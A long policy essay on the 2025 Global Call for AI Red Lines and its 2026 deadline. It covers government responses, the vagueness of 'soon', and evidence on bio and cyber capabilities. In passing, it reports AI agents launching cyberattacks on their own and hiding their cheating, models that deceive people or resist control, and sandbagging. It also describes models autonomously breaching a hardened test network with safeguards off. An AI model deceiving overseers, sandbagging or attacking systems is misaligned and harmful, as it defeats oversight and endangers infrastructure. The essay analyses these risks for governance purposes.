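# Are urgent AI red lines justified? How soon the risks could come, and how to weigh near-term against longer-run risk

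## What the calls for AI red lines ask for, and by when

In AI governance, a red line is a ban on an AI use or behaviour that governments judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have urged governments to agree on such bans internationally, as they did for biological and chemical weapons. The best-known appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, was launched at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025, and its signatories gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach an agreement. Whether that deadline makes sense depends on what they want banned, and on how much time governments need compared with how much they have.

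### Uses and behaviours

Some red lines restrict how people use AI. The organisers' first example would bar states from delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. Their other examples of prohibited uses include mass surveillance, social scoring, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. Other red lines limit what an AI system itself may do, and so bind whoever builds it. The organisers' line on self-replication would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying an AI system capable of copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation.

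*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance to explain the difference between prohibiting a use and prohibiting a behaviour. If states prohibit the use, the authorities may not deploy an AI system to watch a public square, even if the system is able to do so. If states prohibit the behaviour, the developer has to build a system that will not track its owner's neighbours, even when the owner tells it to. The system must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

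The post makes a much harder demand, that developers prove before deployment that a system will stay inside the line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. It says of the makers of today's large language models that "probably they cannot" do this, in which case they would have to redesign their systems. A strictly enforced behavioural red line could therefore keep many current models off the market, which is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of acting early.

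The wording also has to be precise enough to test. The same writers suggest marking where conduct is clearly acceptable and where it is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This works fairly well for unauthorised self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, but badly for "power-seeking", because an agent that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless job is in some sense seeking power.

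The case for some of these prohibitions depends far more on timing than the case for others. A government could give even a poor AI system launch authority today, so a ban on doing so needs no forecast. A ban on self-replication concerns an ability that systems must first acquire, and people can disagree for years about when that will happen. The organisers' division into uses and behaviours only roughly matches this difference. They count the manipulation of whole populations by superhumanly persuasive AI as a use, though it depends on an ability beyond that of human experts. The uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents is listed as a behaviour, even though a company would be the one releasing the software. Judging how the argument about dates applies to a given line therefore requires checking whether the line refers to a capability, and which one.

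### The Global Call and its deadline

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the launch. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026 they counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed at the launch, but the companies' chief executives did not, as Transformer noted in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

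The signatories did not say which red lines they wanted. The organisers offer examples but state that the campaign endorses no specific red lines, and that scientists and diplomats must define them through talks. Leaving the lines undefined probably made the Call easier to sign, but it also left governments to agree on the definitions, the most contentious part of the work, within the same fifteen months.

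A shorter and more definite list already existed. In 2024 participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, issued a statement in Beijing. They called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. Transformer reported that many of them later signed the Global Call too, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. All four lines concern behaviours, so forecasts matter for almost all of the scientists' list.

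The Global Call is fewer than two hundred words long and refers to time in three places. It says that AI could "soon" far surpass human capabilities, and that many experts warn it will become increasingly difficult for people to exert meaningful control "in the coming years". It also says governments should reach an agreement "by the end of 2026", with the red lines operational and robustly enforced. Only the deadline for governments is a specific date. The Call does not calculate it from a forecast of the technology, so the deadline would be the same whether "soon" meant 2027 or 2035.

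The signatories also held different views of the technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not "fully endorse the word 'soon'", but he signed anyway because "we have let too much slide". The list of names is therefore weak evidence that experts expect superhuman AI within a few years, and better evidence that people with quite different expectations want rules early.

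The Global Call for AI Red Lines explains its 2026 deadline in its FAQ. It argues that waiting could leave less room, technically and politically, for effective intervention, while harm across borders becomes sharply more likely. The FAQ points to dangers that once seemed speculative but that researchers had begun to observe, such as models that deceive people or resist control. It also cites 2025 assessments in which Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse as medium for its newest models and OpenAI rated it as high for its own. Superhuman programming ability, it adds, could accelerate AI progress further, and it mentions a median forecast of 2027 for AI that can replicate itself across the internet.

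These are reasons to hurry, but none of them favours December 2026 over, say, June 2027, and in that answer the organisers don't estimate how long an agreement would take to negotiate or what it would cost. The date fits the diplomatic calendar more closely than it fits any forecast. The organisers hoped that a "coalition of the willing" would carry the idea through the G7, the G20 and BRICS, and that the UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable. States could endorse a first set at India's AI summit in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meeting in Geneva in July, could then sum up a worldwide consultation in an outcome document. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would have been initiated to welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of ministers would have jointly launched negotiations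 on a binding treaty.

The signatories and the organisers set different goals for the end of 2026. The signatories asked for red lines to be in operation, with enforcement, by then, while the organisers' plan has treaty negotiations only just starting. Calling the deadline absurd or modest is therefore unclear without saying which goal is meant.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The first half of 2026 brought discussion and little else. The organisers report six workshops in six months, at which the same six areas of concern came up each time:

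- uplift (the extra ability to do harm that a person gains by using an AI system) towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The organisers read this as a sign of convergence. It is only a weak sign, because they convened the workshops themselves and agreement on topics comes well before agreement on prohibitions. One workshop took place in Delhi during the Indian summit, but in their account of their progress the organisers report no endorsement of red lines by the states attending.

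In March a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former leaders issued another appeal, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). In June the G7 leaders, meeting in Evian, France, pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they asked officials to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The organisers had wanted a document defining the lines to come out of Geneva in July. When two of them next appealed to governments, in September, they cited no such document and still asked for negotiations to open.

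On 21 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carried signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Campaigners soon gave the figure as "more than 27", but that counts heads of state and government, not countries.

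The leaders insist that AI must remain under human control. They call on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a rule or safeguard starts to apply. The leaders do not name any prohibited uses or behaviours or set a date.

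Two days after that, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Executives of three leading AI companies briefed it, BNN Bloomberg reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches of the General Debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. De Mooij also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

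Despite the attention, the United States still opposed global governance of AI. Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against drifting towards global governance. Transformer had predicted at the launch of the Global Call that American opposition would be the main obstacle, and it remained the main obstacle a year later.

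On 24 September CeSIA and The Future Society adjusted their request, joining the group AI Safety Connect in a new appeal, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then continues that research. The signatories want governments to limit it, using a common threshold that outsiders verify, until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They also ask for an authority with power to enforce the rules, auditors who choose the scope of their own tests, and shutdown mechanisms for a crisis. They recall the end-of-2026 deadline, but now ask governments to prioritise one threshold over the rest and to negotiate "now".

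The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also signed, took a similar position in its own name. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted the limit on self-improvement imposed immediately.

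The closest thing to an agreement came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted leaders and company executives in Paris and by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch version lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they operate, even during training and internal use. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

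CeSIA said the declaration had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

The Global Call's organisers say that a treaty should rest on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. The Paris text contains no list of prohibitions and no penalties. It leaves developers to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing arrangements. The signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems, but they leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism for this would help.

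Earlier laws and agreements fall short for different reasons. The EU's AI Act legally bans certain uses, but only within the EU. All 193 UNESCO members adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This is a red line between rivals, but it covers only one use and includes no verification. By early December 2026, no public agreement fitted the signatories' description, and neither the September statement nor the Paris Declaration had launched the treaty negotiations the organisers had planned.

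Officials' target dates have moved to 2027. In November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that the United Kingdom wanted to broker a global agreement during its coming presidency of the G20, and on 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's intended subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

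### Arrival dates and lead times

How much a year's delay matters depends on quantities that the campaigners leave vague. A capability's arrival date is the date on which AI first has it. Nobody knows that date in advance, so a careful forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible dates, and these probabilities make up the forecaster's timeline. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the capability a 50% chance of having arrived. The figures below are invented and describe two forecasters considering the same capability, such as unauthorised self-replication.

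| Chance that the capability has arrived by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 25% | 50% | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 12% | 30% | 42% | 50% |

A's median date for the capability is the end of 2028, and B's is the end of 2035. The medians alone are a poor summary, because B also gives a roughly one-in-eight chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, and A gives a 15% chance that it arrives after 2035 or never.

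Lead time is the time from starting work on a prohibition to its being in force and enforced. Suppose it is four years and governments start in January 2027. The prohibition then takes effect at the end of 2030, and the chance that the capability already exists by then is 70% on A's figures and 30% on B's. If governments wait two years before starting, the chances rise to 78% and 42%. The delay adds eight percentage points for A and twelve for B, so a late median date is not, by itself, a reason to wait. The increase is larger for B because B thinks a prohibition started in 2027 would probably be in time, while A thinks it would probably be too late even then.

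### The argument for urgency

Such a comparison is only part of the case, which also needs claims about harm, politics and cost. The organisers of the Global Call supply most of the argument. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who signed the Call, supplied other parts in September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. The argument has five premises, and its conclusion is that governments should start making the prohibitions now.

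Urgency depends on both how soon the capability could arrive and how long governments would take to act. There is no need to hurry if governments can act within weeks, or if the capability is a century away. Someone who doubts the first premise, as Marcus does, can still accept the conclusion if agreements take long enough and acting early has few enough downsides.

1. The capabilities could arrive soon. The word "could" matters here, since even a forecaster with a late median date may give an early arrival a chance too large to ignore.
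2. Harm could follow quickly once a capability exists, leaving little time to respond. Bengio told the Council that AI agents had already launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide their cheating.
3. Agreements take long to make. In a little over fourteen months of appeals, summits and declarations, governments had not produced an agreed list of prohibitions.
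4. Acting later would be harder. The organisers expect less technical and political room for intervention, and Bengio described companies that say they are locked in a race to build more powerful systems.
5. Acting early costs less than the loss it averts. This varies enormously from line to line. Keeping AI away from launch authority costs next to nothing, while a ban on every system whose developer cannot prove compliance could take widely used products off the market.

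## What "soon" means in these claims

The argument for urgency starts from the premise that dangerous capabilities could arrive soon. The Global Call for AI Red Lines states this premise as "AI could soon far surpass human capabilities", but does not define the event, give its probability or specify how many years count as soon. As a result, people who share a forecast can still disagree about the sentence, and its signatories can hold very different forecasts.

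### Event, probability and time

Software has beaten people at arithmetic for decades, so surpassing human capabilities must mean more than outperforming people at one task. It might mean AI that does everything at least as well as people do, or AI that far exceeds them, and the two could arrive many years apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the gap between human-level AI and an AI that, if given labs and factories, could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, a 50% chance that it is under ten, and a 75% chance that it is under fifty. By those estimates, if human-level AI arrived in 2030, there would be a 25% chance that the more advanced AI would arrive in 2080 or later.

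The events that the organisers cite to explain the deadline, superhuman programming and self-replication, could both happen well before AI surpasses people in general.

"Could" is no more definite. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the CIA's national intelligence estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, noted that an analyst who writes that the Soviets "could" develop a radar may mean either that this is possible or that they already have the means to do it. If the Call's "could" only means "possible", the sentence is true at any probability above zero. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the example of ten horses at the starting gate, any of which might possibly win, including one with three legs. The signatories presumably meant a higher probability than that, but they did not give one.

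One signatory, Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, made a much stronger claim than "could soon" when he wrote that humanity will meet an intelligence higher than its own "within a few years".

### Same timeline, different answers

Suppose two government advisers, Ines and Karl, both give AI that outperforms people at every task a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 50% within ten and 90% within forty. Ines calls this soon, because a 10% chance of such an upheaval within three years is enough to plan for. Karl says it isn't soon, because the AI probably won't arrive within three years and is as likely as not to take more than ten.

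Ines and Karl would accept the same bets, so no discovery about AI would settle their argument. They may still have an important disagreement about how large a chance justifies acting, but that disagreement is about downsides and tolerance for risk.

A third adviser, Lena, gives the same event a 1% chance within three years, 10% within ten and 50% within forty. Lena also says "not soon" but, unlike Karl, disagrees with Ines about the dates, and evidence about AI could bring their estimates closer together. Asking everyone for the probability of the same event by the same date would distinguish the two disputes.

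The philosopher Toby Ord thinks much of the public argument resembles the one between Ines and Karl. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he observes that people worried about AI say the world could be transformed within a few years, while more cautious people say ten to twenty years is more likely. Both are true on his own timeline, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

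Clearer language would not remove all of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute some of it to differing definitions, but they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

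In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) and members of the public on when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. These dates may be out of date, but the nine-year spread can't be due to the vagueness of "soon", because all three groups were asked about the same defined event.

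### How the question changes the forecast

Researchers can give puzzling answers even when the terms are carefully defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

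The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two should therefore be close. The 2016 and 2022 surveys in the series also found a gap of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two groups' dates differ so much. The groups answered slightly different questionnaires. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or thought about adoption despite the instructions. The gap therefore reflects more than the change of one word, but it is too large for anyone to quote either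 date as what AI researchers believe without giving the question.

In a cleaner test, the researchers varied only the form of the answer. They asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, answers in the first form put the 50% date 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the well-known 2047 date is partly a result of that choice.

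The way a question is asked can change probability estimates even more than dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes an example from 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance as "1 in X" and gave the odds of some other events for comparison, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People find very small probabilities especially hard to express, so an effect that large is unlikely for most questions about dates.

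The survey of AI authors was still the latest large one of its kind in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Its dates reflect opinion from 2023, when forecasts were already changing quickly. The 2047 figure had been 2060 a year earlier. The lesson about wording still applies. "Far surpass human capabilities" is looser than either of the survey's definitions, so it leaves at least as much room for readers to picture different events.

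### What readers hear in "could" and "likely"

Kent became interested in such words after an embarrassment in March 1951. The CIA's Board of National Estimates had told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all worked on the text and agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent wondered whether the board had spent months "seeming to agree" on estimates without actually agreeing.

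A colleague followed this up with a questionnaire, which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers completed. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within ten percentage points of the most common answer. These are some of the analysts' results:

| Expression | Most common reading | Analysts within ten points of it |
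|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |

Policy officers also disagreed about what "could" means. Wark asked about "next few years", though not about "soon", and 34% of respondents took the phrase to mean two to five years, 30% two to four, and 19% two to three. These answers varied much less than those for "could", which suggests that even a rough phrase about time would have given governments more information than "soon" does.

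"Likely" is better than "could", but people still differ over what it means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, gives the example of one reader who takes it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Official definitions vary as well. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but 60–90% in NATO's intelligence doctrine.

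Publishing a definition of a probability term doesn't ensure that people will read it as intended. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's terms, in work summarised in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Readers' numbers often didn't match the IPCC's, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. Readers also pulled their estimates towards the middle, making high probabilities too low and low ones too high. They will therefore see less difference than there is between the views of a scientist who thinks a disaster very likely and one who thinks it very unlikely.

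*Verbal probabilities* reports that people interpret vague probabilities differently depending on how severe or memorable the danger is, so readers may infer different odds from "could" in a claim about engineered pandemics than in one about spam. It also notes that organisations still prefer words because numbers can look falsely precise. That is a fair worry, but a range such as 10–30% addresses it better than "could" does.

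### "Long" timelines have become short

Terms such as "short timelines" have also changed meaning. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, while their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty. As late as 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

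By 2025, many people who argued for "long" timelines expected human-level AI in ten or twenty years, a view that had been considered alarming a decade earlier. Toner thinks the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring, even though it is now considered conservative.

This is a claim about how opinion has moved among people who follow AI closely, and their opinion can be wrong. The public's later date in the 2026 survey suggests that others have moved less. But given that shift, a sceptic who rejects "soon" may still expect human-level AI in 2040, which leaves governments little time for a difficult treaty.

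### Measuring "soon" against the time needed

One way to fix the meaning of "soon" is to compare the arrival date with the time needed to prepare. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Global Call, illustrated this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with a story in which an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond on its return. The reply is absurd even though the aliens are decades away, because there would be so much to do before they came. In a profile for TIME, Will Henshall reports Russell's later view that humanity "returned to the office" in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

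In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell uses the example of an asteroid to make the same point. If astronomers found one due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

For red lines, the period that matters is the lead time, meaning how long a prohibition takes to put in place. Suppose that it again takes four years, and that each adviser's probability rises evenly between the third year and the tenth. Ines and Karl would then each see about a 16% chance that the capability comes first, and Lena about 2%. If the prohibition takes eight years, the figures are 39% and 7%. Ines and Karl can then argue about whether a 16% or 39% chance is too high instead of what "soon" means. How long prohibitions take is a separate, factual question.

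The problem with this definition is that it counts any danger that is slow to prepare for as "soon". A threat becomes "sooner" when a government is slower to prepare, even if the forecast hasn't changed. Russell then expected superintelligent AI in about eighty years, but still wanted work to start at once. The asteroid example goes further, because Russell's reason for starting immediately is that nobody can say in advance how much time is needed. That reasoning could make almost any future danger urgent, however distant.

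The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether such early work would help. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compared Russell's warning to hearing in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. He argued that in such cases people usually do best to gather general resources and wait until they know more about the problem.

This is a good objection to writing detailed rules for systems that nobody can yet describe. It is much weaker against a ban on giving AI nuclear launch authority, which governments can define today, or against limits on abilities that developers already test for. Lead time is a reason to start early only if the early work will be useful.

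It therefore seems better to use "soon" for dates and "time to start" when the comparison with lead time matters. On the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* comes close to this. It says its writers don't know how long smarter-than-human AI will take, but that humanity "should react soon". Here "soon" describes the response, which people can schedule, rather than the AI's arrival.

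### Why coalitions choose vague words, and what it costs

The organisers of the Global Call have explained a similar choice of wording. They hesitated over whether to mention human extinction and left it out because they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible, and most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they regard as a precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had also advised them that policymakers would find this wording more concrete.

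Leaving out "extinction" made the text vaguer and also changed the event it describes, since people could lose control of AI years before any extinction, or without one ever following. The organisers have not given a similar explanation for "soon", but it probably served the same purpose. A named year would have driven away people with later forecasts, perhaps including Gary Marcus, who already had doubts about "soon".

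Another reason to avoid naming a year is that a campaign that said "2027" could be discredited if nothing happened that year. Ord warns that most people treat a forecast year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, whatever probability the forecaster gave it.

But a claim that no date can disprove gives governments little to plan with. A minister who dislikes regulation can read "could soon" as a remote possibility and do nothing, while a campaigner can read it as a near certainty. The coalition also risks ending up like Kent's board, whose members learned how much they disagreed only after they had approved the text. States would discover their disagreement while negotiating the red lines, when they must decide how much to give up for a danger they had never agreed was close.

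A more exact sentence need not lose many signatures if it sets a minimum probability. It should name an event that testers could recognise, give a date, and print the number in the sentence itself, since readers make poor use of separate tables. Forecasters A and B, whose median dates for self-replication were seven years apart, both gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so both could sign this:

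> "We believe there is at least a 10% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keep running there without human help."

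## How near the specific prohibited capabilities are

Governments would negotiate over particular abilities, not superhuman AI in general. Some of these abilities arrived in 2026, while others may be years off. The premise that dangerous capabilities could arrive soon therefore needs a separate check for each red line that campaigners have proposed.

### Biological weapons

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggest banning the use of any AI system that would "facilitate" the making of weapons of mass destruction. Even slight help could count as facilitating, such as saving a trained virologist a few hours of research, and a search engine can do that too. An absolute ban makes more sense if it refers to a large uplift, where AI enables people to build such a weapon who could not have done so without it.

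In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that estimate would change in each of thirteen scenarios in which large language models had gained some ability.

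The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the event would kill at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, so even a probability this small could justify considerable expense.

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Screening DNA orders does not restrict AI, so a prohibition on models is not the only way to reduce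 this danger.

The troubleshooting test already existed, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes it as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Most participants in the forecasting study did not expect models to match the best of five expert teams until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025.

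Taken literally, the experts' figures then imply that the risk is already 1.5%. But an expert who learned the result might just as reasonably decide that the test was easier than it had looked, and that a high score means less than they had thought, since answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested the difference in a randomised trial in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions for laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with models completed all three core tasks,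 compared with 6.6% of the other group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about four people with models and five without.

Parry and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was a success rate of 27% for the group with models and 12% for the group without. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with models. Four successes are too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a true success rate near 27% would almost certainly have produced many more.

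After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most had evidently not based their estimates on what novices could do with a chatbot.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already argued that the models then available to the public added little to what an attacker could find online, and that information is only part of what someone needs to physically make and release a pathogen. The trial fits that view for the models of mid-2025. It is weak evidence about models more than a year newer, and repeating it with those models would fill the most important gap in the evidence. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low if the forecasters overcorrected after guessing much too high the first time.

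The medium and high ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models in 2025 were more cautious than the trial alone would require. Companies use such ratings to decide which safeguards to apply, often before anyone has shown that a real person gained the ability to build a weapon.

### Cyber attack

The organisers' cyber line would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. They list what it should cover at a minimum:

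- mass social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people into giving up their credentials, in a form that novices could run
- autonomous attacks, from start to finish, on hardened critical infrastructure
- the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them

The best evidence on autonomous attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute has built, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier network, but that network was weakly defended and the institute had deliberately left a way in, which it did not do for Zero Energy.

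OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The widely repeated figure of five hours is the time of its fastest run. The institute also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in earlier tests.

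The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had expected the test to remain unbeaten until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public can do with them. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A typical run takes 15 hours, and a competent security team might notice an intruder in that time. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits, including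 the models' single, narrow goal and a small network without cloud services or real users.

Other conditions limited the models' performance. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could all improve it.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, which it first used for GPT-6 Astra. A model qualifies if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second, as OODA Loop explains, is whether it can plan and carry out an entire attack on a tough target given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result supports the rating mainly on the second test.

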